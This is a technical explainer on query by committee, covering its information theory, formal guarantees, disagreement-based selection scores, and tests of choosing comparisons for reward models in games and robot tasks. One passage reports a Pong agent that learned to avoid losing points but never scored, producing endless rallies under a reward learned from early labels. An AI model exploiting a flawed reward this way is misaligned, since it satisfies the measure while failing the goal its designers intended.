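# Query by committee: choosing what to ask by model disagreement, and its use in reward learning

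## How query by committee works and what its theory guarantees

Query by committee is a method for deciding which examples a person should label when labels cost more than raw data. A program fits several models to the existing labels, finds an example on which the models disagree, and asks a person to label it. *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced the method for simple yes/no classifiers. Researchers have since applied it to many other kinds of model, including reward models, which learn from people's choices between two pieces of behaviour.

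A label is the answer that a person or other teacher gives to one question, and a query is a question sent for labelling. In ordinary supervised learning, somebody draws examples at random and labels them all, whereas in active learning the learner chooses its own queries. The fair baseline for any claim that this saves labels is random querying, which uses the same number of labels on inputs drawn uniformly from the same candidates.

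### Why an even split is worth one bit

Suppose a learner has to find a rule that sorts inputs into positive and negative, and that one of the rules it considers gets every input right. Each candidate rule is a hypothesis, and the hypotheses that fit all the labels so far make up the version space. The learner shrinks the version space by getting labels that rule out more hypotheses.

A new input cuts the version space in two. A fraction F of the surviving hypotheses classify it as positive and the remaining 1 − F as negative. If the learner has no reason to favour one survivor over another, the answer will be positive with probability F. A positive answer leaves a fraction F of the version space standing, which is a gain of −log₂ F bits, and a negative answer leaves 1 − F. The expected information gain is therefore

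H(F) = −F log₂ F − (1 − F) log₂ (1 − F).

The expected information from an answer peaks at one bit when F is one half. A 90/10 split yields 0.47 bits and a 99/1 split yields 0.08. Twenty even splits are enough to cut a million equally likely hypotheses down to one, and no strategy can do much better on average, because a yes/no answer carries at most one bit on average.

For most models, nobody can compute F, because the version space has a complicated shape in many dimensions and training returns only a single point inside it. Seung and colleagues instead draw 2k hypotheses at random from the version space to form a committee, then search for an input that k members classify as positive and k as negative. As k grows, the input comes closer to splitting the version space exactly in half.

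The two-member version is the one with proofs behind it:

1. Take an unlabelled input at random from the stream of inputs.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the current version space.
3. If they classify the input alike, discard it and go back to step 1.
4. If they differ, ask for the label, strike out every hypothesis that contradicts it, and go back to step 1.

An input with split F passes this filter with probability 2F(1 − F), which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.18 for 90/10 and 0.02 for 99/1.

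### The high-low game

The simplest case in the 1992 paper is a guessing game. A threshold lies between 0 and 1, with every position equally likely. The learner submits a number and finds out whether it lies above or below the threshold. The version space is the interval between the largest number known to be too low and the smallest known to be too high. Two random points in an interval lie on average a third of its length apart, so a hypothesis drawn from an interval of length V misclassifies a random input with probability V/3, which is 1/3 before any labels.

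With random queries, ten inputs and the threshold cut the unit interval into twelve gaps of average length 1/12. The version space is the two gaps next to the threshold, and the mean error is a third of its average length, so after ten labels the mean error is 2/(3·12), or about 0.056. A committee of two, redrawn for every input, leaves on average 0.6 of the remaining interval after each query, compared with 0.5 for exact bisection. Ten committee queries therefore bring the mean error to 0.6¹⁰/3, or about 0.002.

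| Queries | Expected information per query | Mean error after 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | keeps falling; 0.12 bit for the eleventh | 0.056 |
| Committee of two | 0.84 bit | 0.002 |
| Exact bisection | 1 bit | 0.0003 |

*Information, prediction, and query by committee*, by Freund, Seung and colleagues, gives the 0.84 bit as 7/12 of a nat (the unit of information with natural logarithms). This gain per query stays the same throughout the game, which produces the exponential improvement. Random queries would need about 330 labels to match what the committee achieves with ten. Adding members to the committee can gain at most another 0.16 bit per query.

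Two committee members disagree on a random input with probability V/3, which equals the error, so the learner discards more unlabelled inputs per query as it improves. At an error of 0.002, it screens about 500 inputs for each one it sends for labelling. The time to find a query grows as one over the error, which Seung and colleagues named as the practical drawback of their scheme. This hardly matters where inputs are readily available, but it does where each one takes effort to produce.

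Their other test case was the perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and outputs the sign of the sum. One perceptron had to learn to imitate another. With random inputs, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels per weight, while with a committee it eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by the information gain per query. When there were few labels per weight, a committee of two did almost no better than random queries, and committee size made little difference even later on. These results come from a Monte Carlo simulation and a replica calculation, a technique from statistical physics that is powerful but not rigorous. The calculation also needed a simplifying assumption about how similar hypotheses from different stages of learning are. Large neural networks have many more weights than available labels, so if they behave at all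 like perceptrons in this respect, they may never reach the exponential stage.

### When information does not buy accuracy

In both of these cases, error falls when queries yield high information. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) uses a slightly modified high-low game to show that queries can yield high information without reducing error.

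Suppose there are two thresholds instead of one. Each input consists of a number and a tag, 1 or 2, that indicates which threshold applies, and both tags are equally common. The version space is a rectangle with one side per threshold. A learner that always queries the midpoint for threshold 1 halves the rectangle and gains one bit of information per query, the maximum. But the error depends on the sum of the two sides, not on the area. The side for threshold 1 shrinks toward zero while the other keeps its full length, so the error levels off at 1/6.

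A committee that filters a random stream avoids this problem. Inputs with both tags keep arriving, and the chance that the committee disagrees on an input is proportional to the length of the side that input concerns. Once the first side is a hundredth of the second, about 99 queries in 100 go to the second threshold. The filter uses labels where errors are likely because its inputs come from the same distribution the learner will be tested on. Building the most informative query from scratch removes this protection, and taking only the top-ranked inputs from a pool weakens it.

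Queries built by an algorithm can also be impossible for a person to answer. Freund and colleagues recount that when Baum and Lang had an algorithm compose images of handwritten characters for a person to label, many of the images contained no recognisable character.

In *Diameter-Based Active Learning*, Tosh and Dasgupta (2017) give an algorithm that picks the query that most reduces the average disagreement between the remaining hypotheses. They target disagreement rather than the mass of the version space because, when the goal is low error, a large set of nearly identical hypotheses does no harm.

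### The 1997 guarantee

The main theorem in Freund and colleagues covers classes of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It requires that each query yield at least g bits in expectation, whatever queries and answers came before. Let ε be the error the user will tolerate and δ the accepted chance of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two-member algorithm stops with an error below ε after seeing fewer than m₀ unlabelled inputs and asking for fewer than n₀ labels, where

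m₀ = max { 4d/(eδ), (160(d + 1)/(gε)) · max[6, ln(80(d + 1)/(εδ²g))]² }

n₀ = (10(d + 1)/g) · ln(4m₀/δ).

The number of labels thus grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

The proof compares the information in the queried labels with the information in the labels of the whole stream. A class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most (em/d)^d ways, so the labels of all m inputs in the stream contain only on the order of d·log m bits. Each query adds at least g bits on average, so the information from queries grows at least linearly with their number. The queries are a subset of the stream and can't contain more information than all of it, so the gaps between them must grow exponentially. A long gap means that two rules drawn at random from the version space rarely disagree. From the learner's point of view, the true rule is also a random draw from the version space, so a rule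 drawn this way is rarely wrong.

The same reasoning gives a stopping rule. After n queries, the algorithm stops once it has rejected more than (1/ε)·ln(π²(n + 1)²/(3δ)) inputs in a row. For an error ε of 0.01, a failure probability δ of 0.1 and 50 queries, that is about 1,140 rejections.

For one family of problems, Freund and colleagues found a lower bound on g that does not depend on dimension. The hypotheses are points in a ball, and each input is a flat cut through the ball in some direction, at a uniformly random distance from the centre. The version space stays convex after any series of cuts. The convex shape that gives the committee the least information is a pair of cones joined at their bases, and even there a query yields at least 1/9 + 7/(18 ln 2), or about 0.672 bits. Random cuts in high dimensions yield far less, because most of them remove only a sliver of the version space.

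With a VC dimension of 10, g = 0.672, a target error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.1, the theorem gives bounds of about 3,560 labels and 70 million unlabelled inputs. The classical bound for random labels, which Freund and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, is roughly 83,000 at the same settings. Both label bounds are too loose for planning a budget, and their ratio doesn't estimate the saving. The theorem is more useful for showing how slowly the committee's label bound grows as the target error shrinks. At an error of 0.001, it rises only to about 3,980, while the classical bound passes a million.

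For perceptrons, the guarantee is weaker than its usual summary suggests. The proof requires every remaining hypothesis to lie within a cone around some known direction, a condition the paper calls "annoying". In d dimensions, the guaranteed information gain is also multiplied by α^(5d), where α is the cosine of the cone's half-angle. In ten dimensions, a half-angle of 26 degrees (α = 0.9) guarantees only 0.0035 bit. A half-angle of 8 degrees (α = 0.99) guarantees 0.41 bit, but the learner must first use labels from random, unfiltered examples to narrow the hypotheses that far. So in the proof, as in the 1992 simulation, the committee's advantage comes late in learning.

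### What the theory assumes

These results share five assumptions:

- the labels contain no errors;
- the true rule is among the hypotheses;
- the learner knows the prior distribution from which the true rule comes;
- it can draw hypotheses exactly at random, by that prior, from the version space;
- inputs arrive independently from one fixed distribution, which is also the test distribution.

The assumption that the prior is correct is the least worrying. Freund and colleagues proved that query by committee still works with a wrong prior, as long as that prior never understates the probability of any set of rules by more than a constant factor. The bound on the number of unlabelled inputs grows by about the square of that factor, while the bound on the number of labels grows only with its logarithm.

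In the original algorithm, a single wrong answer caused by noise permanently eliminates the true rule. Dasgupta and Tosh (2018), in *Structural query-by-committee*, instead multiplied the weight of each hypothesis that contradicts an answer by e^(−β). They proved that the weight on the true rule tends to one if the set of hypotheses is finite, the true rule starts with some weight, the right answer to every question is more likely than any wrong one by at least a margin λ, and β is no larger than λ/2. For example, if a teacher is right three times in four, the margin is 0.5 and β can be at most 0.25, so one contradiction reduces a hypothesis's weight by at most about 22%.

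Random queries would also converge, so convergence alone doesn't mean that query by committee saves labels. In simulations with noisy labels, query by committee beat random queries at every noise level. On handwritten digits with correct labels, it needed 1,250 labels to reach the error that random queries reached with 2,500. That saving is worthwhile but far from exponential.

More general theory also favours active learning. Without noise, Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, proved that one can convert any passive learner for a class of finite VC dimension into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels. With noise, or with no perfect rule in the class, Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, describe savings that range from exponential to almost none, depending on the hypotheses and the inputs. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning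 Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, has since shown that some gain is always available, and that the leading term in the number of labels is multiplied by a factor proportional to the error of the best rule in the class. The two results are compatible because the saving is large if the best rule errs 2% of the time but small if it does little better than chance. Hanneke's 2025 result is for a new algorithm, so it doesn't imply the same gain for a committee.

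The assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution fails whenever their source changes during training, as it does when a reward model scores the behavior of an agent that is still learning.

Practice differs most from the proofs in how it handles the random draws. Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby say in *Query By Committee Made Real* that nobody had implemented the original algorithm unchanged, because drawing from the version space took unreasonably long. They noticed that, for linear classifiers with a uniform prior, it is enough to draw from the part of the version space that lies in the span of the inputs already queried and the new one. After k queries, that part has at most k + 1 dimensions, however many the inputs have, and a random walk can explore it. On an artificial problem in 15 dimensions, their version reached about 0.7% error with 120 labels, compared with 6% for a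 support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) trained on labels for randomly chosen inputs.

The two learners also differ, so the choice of queries explains only part of that gap. On a second task, telling men from women in photographs, the support vector machine did better when trained on the committee's queries than on randomly chosen examples, but still worse than the committee's own classifier.

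Most people who use a committee today build it more crudely, by training several copies of a model from different random starting points and hoping that the copies spread over the version space. Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2019) tested this in *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning*, using perceptrons with 2,000 weights and a fixed pool of ten inputs per weight. No choice of queries that ignores the labels can beat halving the version space each time, and with a fixed pool, no choice at all can beat labelling the entire pool. An algorithm that directly estimated how each query would split the version space gained close to one bit per query until it reached the pool's limit. The committee of separately trained copies did worse, and adding members barely helped, most likely because the copies covered too little of the version space. It even did worse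 than training a single perceptron and querying the inputs nearest its decision boundary, which also took less computing.

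## How to choose comparisons for a reward model by disagreement

A reward model assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's movements or a chatbot's answer. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent then learns by trial and error to earn high numbers. People find it hard to score behaviour consistently, but they can usually tell which of two examples is better. Each comparison is a yes/no query about a pair, so a committee can help choose the pairs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games this way, using people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long.

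### Turning comparisons into a reward

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links rewards to choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards that the reward model gives to two clips, each summed over all the moments in the clip. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum, over all labelled pairs, of

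−μ ln P − (1 − μ) ln(1 − P),

where μ is 1 if the person preferred clip 1, 0 if they preferred clip 2 and ½ if they called it a tie. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so comparisons can't fix the zero point of the scale. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That makes it a close relative of the perceptron, with a probability in place of a hard yes or no.

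The plain formula predicts that people almost never choose the worse clip when the gap is large. Real people make mistakes at any gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. The predicted probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9P, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so one mistake adds at most 3.0 to the training loss. The assumption also limits how much information an answer can provide. Even if half the models are sure of one clip and half are sure of the other, the answer provides 0.71 bits instead of one.

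### The 2017 procedure

1. Before the agent has learned anything, people compare clips of its random behaviour. These make up a quarter of all comparisons in the robot tasks and 500 of 5,500 in the Atari games.
2. The program fits three reward models. Each trains on its own sample of the labelled comparisons, drawn with replacement until it is as large as the full set. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct comparisons, so the models learn from somewhat different evidence. The agent's reward is the average of their outputs, after rescaling.
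3. The program draws pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, ten times as many as it will ask about.
4. Each model predicts which clip a person would prefer, and the program keeps the tenth of the pairs on which the predictions vary most.
5. A person watches each remaining pair and picks a clip, declares a tie or clicks "can't tell", in which case the program drops the pair. An answer takes three to five seconds on average.
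6. The models train on the enlarged set while the agent goes on learning from their latest rewards. The cycle then returns to step 2.

The labelling rate falls during training. In the robot tasks, the rate after T frames is proportional to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), so it falls to half its initial value after two million frames and to an eleventh after 20 million. The Atari schedule has the same form, with five million in place of two million. This gives the agent a usable reward early on and leaves some labels for behaviour it discovers only later.

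The word "vary" in step 4 can be read in more than one way. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, take it to mean the variance of the votes. If a fraction v of the models favour clip 1, the score is v(1 − v). Three models can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the score is either 0 or 2/9. Like the original two-member filter, it separates disputed pairs from undisputed ones but gives all disputed pairs the same score. If a third of the candidates are disputed, chance decides which of those a person sees.

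Christiano and colleagues call their selection rule "a crude approximation", and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing queries at random. They would have preferred to rank queries by the expected value of the information each answer would provide.

### What the selection scores measure

Suppose a committee has k members, and member i gives clip 1 a probability pᵢ of winning. Let p̄ be the average of these probabilities and H the entropy function from the theory of even splits. Four scores are in common use:

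- variance of votes: v(1 − v);
- variance of probabilities: (1/k) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²;
- entropy of the mean prediction: H(p̄);
- information gain: H(p̄) − (1/k) Σ H(pᵢ).

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced the information-gain score under the name BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. BALD extends the 1992 calculation to noisy answers. Without noise, every member predicts 0 or 1, so the subtracted term is zero and the score is again the entropy of the split. With noise, the subtracted term removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew which member was right. As *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, the score is high only if the average prediction is uncertain while each member is confident, which means the members contradict one another.

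Three pairs of clips show how the scores differ for a committee of three:

| Predictions | Entropy of mean | Variance of votes | Variance of probabilities | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 or 2/9, depending on tie-breaks | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 bit | 2/9 | 0.107 | 0.35 bit |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.41 bit | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.006 bit |

If all three committee members predict 0.5 for a pair, they agree that the answer is a coin toss. The uncertainty is label noise, so the answer won't show which member is right. If they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they disagree, and the answer will favour some members over others. Entropy gives both pairs the top score of one bit. It even ranks the first pair above one with predictions of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, which has an entropy of 0.93 bit but an information gain of 0.65 bit.

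The variance of the committee members' predicted probabilities usually ranks pairs in much the same order as information gain, except when predictions are near certainty. Predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have almost the same variance as 0.01, 0.01 and 0.19, about 0.007, but the information gain is 0.019 bit for the first set and 0.078 bit for the second. The second gain is larger because a surprising answer can discredit a member that was nearly certain, whereas no single answer is strong evidence for or against members that all predict close to even odds.

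Votes ignore how confident the members are, which has advantages and drawbacks. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) gives the example of a learner that must predict heads or tails for coins of different colours. Four models put the chance of heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60 for red coins, and at 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55 for blue ones. Entropy is close to one bit for both colours. But all four models predict heads for red, so more red labels would probably not change the prediction, whereas the vote on blue is tied.

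The information gain for the blue coin is only 0.007 bit, so a learner using this score would also ignore it. Choosing by votes works better if the aim is to call every coin correctly. For a reward model, a pair like the blue coin matters less, because an agent loses little by confusing two clips that people find almost equally good.

In practice, the score with the better theory does not clearly perform better. Shin and colleagues compared vote variance with information gain on 16 control tasks, using recorded behaviour and simulated answers. With an ensemble as the committee, vote variance produced the better agent in ten tasks and information gain in six. Five of the tasks had passed a check that an agent does markedly worse when trained with a meaningless reward. In those five, vote variance did better in three and information gain in two. With three training runs per task, differences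 this small could easily be chance.

### Ways to build the committee

All of these scores depend on how well the members represent the reward functions that the labels still allow. Resampling the labels, as in 2017, makes members differ where a few comparisons provide much of the evidence, but each member then learns from fewer distinct labels. Training every member on all the labels from different random starting weights avoids this. Shin and colleagues found that different starting weights alone made the reward functions diverse enough, but Cui and colleagues' results with separately trained perceptrons are a reason for caution.

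Dropout takes less computing than an ensemble because it needs only one network. The program switches off random units during training and again at prediction time, and treats repeated passes through the network as the committee. In Shin and colleagues' tests, which applied dropout to the last layer, an ensemble beat it in 13 of the 16 tasks when both used vote variance, and in all five tasks where the reward clearly mattered. If labels are the main expense, dropout will probably cost more overall, despite the savings on computing.

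The closest substitute for the random draws in the theory is to sample from an approximate posterior, the probability distribution over models given the labels. This doesn't require a version space, which Argamon-Engelson and Dagan note is of little use for probabilistic models because almost any model could have produced the labels with some probability. For a coin that has come up heads x times in N flips, they draw estimates of the probability of heads from a distribution around x/N that narrows as N grows. Committee members therefore differ most where there is little data. Sampling this way is easy for coins and manageable for linear models, but nobody can do it exactly for a large network, so most users use ensembles instead.

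### Which assumptions of the theory fail

The 1997 guarantee assumes correct labels, but people contradict themselves. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, cite a study in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. When the same pairs came up on different days, 10–18% of the answers to certain pairs differed from the person's own majority choice. People were less consistent on pairs they found difficult. One inconsistent answer changes a Bradley-Terry fit only a little, but choosing comparisons by votes or entropy means asking people to compare many nearly equal options, where their answers are least reliable.

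The guarantee also relies on fresh random draws from the version space, so that any rule that still fits the labels could be drawn and expose a mistake. Three networks with the same design and largely the same data may share a mistake. They then agree on the pairs it affects, so the procedure never selects those pairs for labeling.

Finally, the reward model's inputs change as the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all labels at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. They therefore gathered labels throughout training, and in the Atari games they trained the reward models on only the latest 3,000 labels. The stopping rule of Freund and colleagues is also less reliable here, because a long run of agreement covers only the agent's current behavior.

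Keswani and colleagues simulated what happens when assumptions about the person are wrong. Their simulated people mostly judged options by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. One learner chose pairs by information gain, another chose the pair nearest its decision boundary, and a control chose pairs at random. They scored each learner by how often it predicted the person's choice on 1,000 new pairs.

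Some of these people changed their minds partway through. Both active learners were ahead of random queries before the change. With five features and a change after ten comparisons, the information-gain learner regained its lead within about ten more if the person had only narrowed their attention to the feature they already cared about most. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active learners did no better than random queries for the rest of the run, and sometimes worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to refine an estimate of the person's old preferences.

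The effect of noise depended on its source. If the person had stable values but misjudged the difference between two options, information gain still beat random queries, even with a lot of noise. If the person's weights varied from one question to the next, then at nearly every noise level neither active method had an advantage. A Bradley-Terry model describes the first case fairly well but not the second, so a good fit to noisy answers in general doesn't guarantee that active selection will help.

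The advantage also shrank when the learner had the wrong kind of model. When simulated people decided by if-then rules, a linear learner using information gain was only marginally better than random queries after 30 comparisons if there were many features, and no better if there were few. Hiding some of the features that the person used had a similar effect. These results all come from simulations, so they show how active selection can fail but not how often it does with real labellers.

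### Choosing comparisons without a committee

Experimental design, a branch of statistics, can rank comparisons using a single model. Let d be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses. For a linear reward, Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information of the comparison, which measures how precisely its answer pins down the reward weights, as

I = P(1 − P) · d dᵀ.

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when one response has a 90% chance of winning. A D-optimal design picks the set of pairs for which the sum of these matrices has the largest determinant. If M is the sum so far, adding a pair raises the logarithm of the determinant by ln(1 + P(1 − P) · dᵀM⁻¹d). The term dᵀM⁻¹d approximates the variance of the estimated reward difference, which a committee instead estimates from the spread of its members. Adding a pair to the set also lowers the value of its near-duplicates,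 even before anyone has labeled the pair.

The weakness is the linear model, because a language model's features usually come from inside the network, and training the whole network changes them. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good the approximation is in that case.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) object that standard designs reduce uncertainty even where the preferred response is already clear. Their rule computes a confidence interval for each reward difference and scores each pair by the interval's half-width minus the size of the estimated difference. A pair with an estimated difference of 2 and a half-width of 1.5 scores −0.5, because the whole interval lies on one side of zero. A pair with a difference of 0.2 and a half-width of 0.6 scores 0.4 and ranks higher, although its interval is narrower.

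They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, d pairs have unrelated features, and all have a reward difference of 1 except one near-tie with a difference of ε. A rule that uses only the width of the intervals needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every pair right, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in the features.

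Half of those 200 labels go to the one near-tie. That is worthwhile if the goal is to order every pair correctly, but an agent would lose little reward if the model got this pair wrong. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained on it.

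## Tests against random queries in games and robot control

Most tests of disagreement in reward learning use video games or simulated robots. Researchers know the true reward in these tasks, so a program can answer the comparisons in place of a person, and the final score measures how well the agent learned.

### What a fair test holds equal

Active selection can beat random queries for reasons that have nothing to do with the questions it picks. A fair test therefore gives both sides the same:

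- number of labels, including any that the learner receives before selection starts;
- candidate pool;
- reward model, because averaging several networks can improve predictions even if the queries are random;
- schedule for retraining the reward model and the agent.

A test against random queries also needs enough runs, because reinforcement learning results vary widely between runs. If two methods' results have the same standard deviation and each method is run three times, their averages must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant in a t-test at the 5% level. The threshold falls to 1.5 with five runs each and 0.64 with 20.

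Computing costs also matter. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of training on an Atari game cost about $25 in rented computing, and that 5,000 labels took five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of labels would have saved about $18, so a selection method that did this but doubled the computing would have cost more than it saved. The savings would be larger if the labellers were highly paid experts, such as surgeons.

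### The 2017 ablation

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed or changed one component of their system at a time. They used 700 labels and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 labels and three runs for each Atari game. A program supplied the labels by preferring whichever clip earned more true reward, so labelling mistakes can't explain why choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random in some tasks. They published the results as learning curves and did not investigate the cause.

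The "random queries" version is the right baseline for measuring the effect of active selection, because it kept the three networks and changed only how queries were chosen. The "no ensemble" version is easy to confuse with it. That version had a single network, so it had no disagreement to measure and also chose queries at random. The gap between it and the full system includes the benefit of averaging across networks as well as any effect of active selection.

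Because a quarter of the robot-task labels came before any training, informed selection could affect at most 525 of the 700.

### Seven explanations for a mixed result

Two years later, Clarke (2019) took up the question in an Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, and tested seven possible explanations. The reward model might need retraining from scratch after each batch of labels, or the batches might be too large. The selection score or the method of estimating uncertainty might be wrong, or the uncertainty estimates might be poor whatever the method. The task might be too easy, or informative clips might be too rare.

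Most of the tests used CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The committee had five networks, and a program gave the labels. Clarke counted how many labels it took before the agent reached the standard threshold for solving the task. In a first attempt, choosing queries by information gain did no better than choosing them at random. Results varied so much that Clarke averaged 40 runs to shrink the error bars.

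Retraining the reward model from scratch helped, but it helped random queries as well, so it couldn't explain why active selection had no lead.

Batch size mattered more. The agent needed fewer labels when information gain picked one pair at a time than when it picked ten. The program scores all the candidates before anyone answers, so it can pick ten similar pairs even when one answer would make the other nine mostly redundant. The evidence is limited, with 20 runs for batches of ten, six for single queries, and no random baseline at either size. Some of the improvement may have come from updating the models more often.

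With both changes in place, Clarke tested four selection scores with the ensemble and one, information gain, with dropout. Over 20 runs each, none differed significantly from random queries. Two of the ensemble scores, variation ratios and the entropy of the mean prediction, rank yes/no questions in the same order, so the ensemble tests effectively covered three scores.

Clarke next tested whether the committee's uncertainty estimates were any good. Clarke drew 50 candidate pairs and added 50 copies of one of them, so a random batch of five contained 2.5 copies on average. Random queries did much worse than before, while queries chosen by information gain were hardly affected. The committee's estimates evidently distinguished pairs it had already been trained on from new ones. This is a modest result, since a few lines of code can delete exact copies before a random draw. Near-copies, which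 are common when an agent repeats itself, are harder to filter out.

In the same test, filling half the pool with copies should have lowered the information per candidate, but the committee's average estimate of it rose from 0.06 to 0.16. Clarke concluded that the estimates were unreliable with so few labels. CartPole took only about 30 labels to solve, and in an image-classification study that Clarke cites, information gain had no clear lead before about the fiftieth label. Query by committee was similarly slow to start in the 1992 perceptron simulations.

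### When informative clips are rare

Clarke then ran tests on a four-by-four grid in which the agent has to reach a goal square. In the simplest version, a randomly acting agent earned the reward in 17% of its clips. Active selection did not beat random queries there, though Clarke ran this test only once.

Adding a square of lava near the goal made the reward harder to learn. About 95% of single-step clips now earned nothing, 4% ended in the lava and 1% reached the goal. Two clips that earn nothing tie, so one clip is better than the other in only about one random pair in ten, and only one pair in 50 includes a clip that reaches the goal. Here active selection, whether by information gain or by the spread of the committee's predictions, solved the task with fewer labels than random queries. Choosing queries in batches of ten again did worse than choosing them one at a time.

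These results come from three runs per method. Random queries did worse with an ensemble than with a single network, so the size of the lead over random queries depends on which of the two is the baseline.

Clarke's results suggest three things to check when active selection fails to beat random queries:

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs few labels | Random queries reach the target within about 50 labels | Query at random |
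| Batches are redundant | Scores for the rest of a batch collapse once the model has trained on its first answer | Retrain the reward model and rescore the pool after every answer |
| The pool has no informative pairs | Even the selected pairs are mostly ties | Draw a larger pool or collect more varied behaviour |

Pairs can be rescored after every answer without repeating the most compute-intensive step, retraining the agent. In each round, Clarke drew one pool of pairs, picked the best pair, got its label, retrained the reward model and picked again from the same pool. Clarke retrained the agent only at the end of the round.

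The size of the pool limits how much any selection score can help. The 2017 procedure, which Clarke followed, draws ten candidates for each label, so a round of five labels has 50 candidates. At the lava grid's rates, such a pool contains one pair with a goal clip on average, and 37% of pools contain none. If goal clips were ten times rarer, about 90% of pools would contain none. Scoring every possible pair would solve this but soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 clips form about 500,000 pairs.

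Sometimes an agent produces no good behaviour to ask about. This may happen in the Atari racing game Enduro, where an agent that explores at random hardly ever passes another car. The human labellers in the 2017 experiments got round this by rewarding any progress towards passing a car. Their agent did better than one trained on the game's own score with the same learning algorithm, an improvement that no rule for selecting queries would have produced.

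### Tests on recorded behaviour

Shin and colleagues avoided the exploration problem by drawing all their queries from existing recordings, which also supplied the data for training the agent. They scaled the results so that a random agent scores 0 and one trained on the true reward scores 100. These are the averages over three runs for the five tasks in which the reward clearly mattered:

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, vote variance | Ensemble, information gain |
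|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Vote variance beat random queries in four of the five tasks. According to the paper's discussion, it beat them in all five, but random queries did best in merging traffic.

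A single run can change these averages a lot. Shin and colleagues also report an interquartile mean, which for three runs gives two thirds of the weight to the middle one. By that measure, vote variance's lead shrinks from 15 points to 7 in the small maze, from 15 to 1 in the medium maze and from 18 to 2 for the half-cheetah, but grows from 25 to 63 in the kitchen. Vote variance was ahead in all 15 tasks for which they give this figure, but its median lead was only 2.3 points. The ensembles had seven networks, and Shin and colleagues don't say whether the random baseline also averaged seven.

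In the paper's separate half-cheetah test, vote variance scored 41.6 and random queries scored 34.2. This 22% lead is also hard to interpret, because the numbers are interquartile means of three runs with no unit or spread. If they are raw scores, the gap is about 2.5% of the difference between a random agent's score (−286) and that of an agent trained on the true reward (11). Vote variance led whether the learner started with 25, 50 or 100 random labels, and its lead was largest at 50. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 labels were too few to train a useful ensemble and that 100 were nearly enough without active selection.

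The choice of learning algorithm can reverse the result. When Shin and colleagues trained the agents with a second algorithm, conservative Q-learning, vote variance did worse than random queries in both mazes, scoring 54.8 against 87.0 in the small one and 33.1 against 41.1 in the medium one. Information gain beat random queries in both.

The benefit is clearer in the reward models than in the agents. After ten rounds of queries, reward models trained on queries chosen by vote variance predicted held-out comparisons better than those trained on random queries in all six tasks that Shin and colleagues checked, averaging 91% accuracy against 86%. One of the six was merging traffic, where the agent trained using vote variance had done worse. Dropout with vote variance also produced more accurate reward models in all six tasks, but its agents did worse than those trained on random queries in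 four of the five tasks in the table. Anyone claiming that a method saves labels should therefore specify whether it needs fewer labels to reach a given accuracy or to train a good agent.

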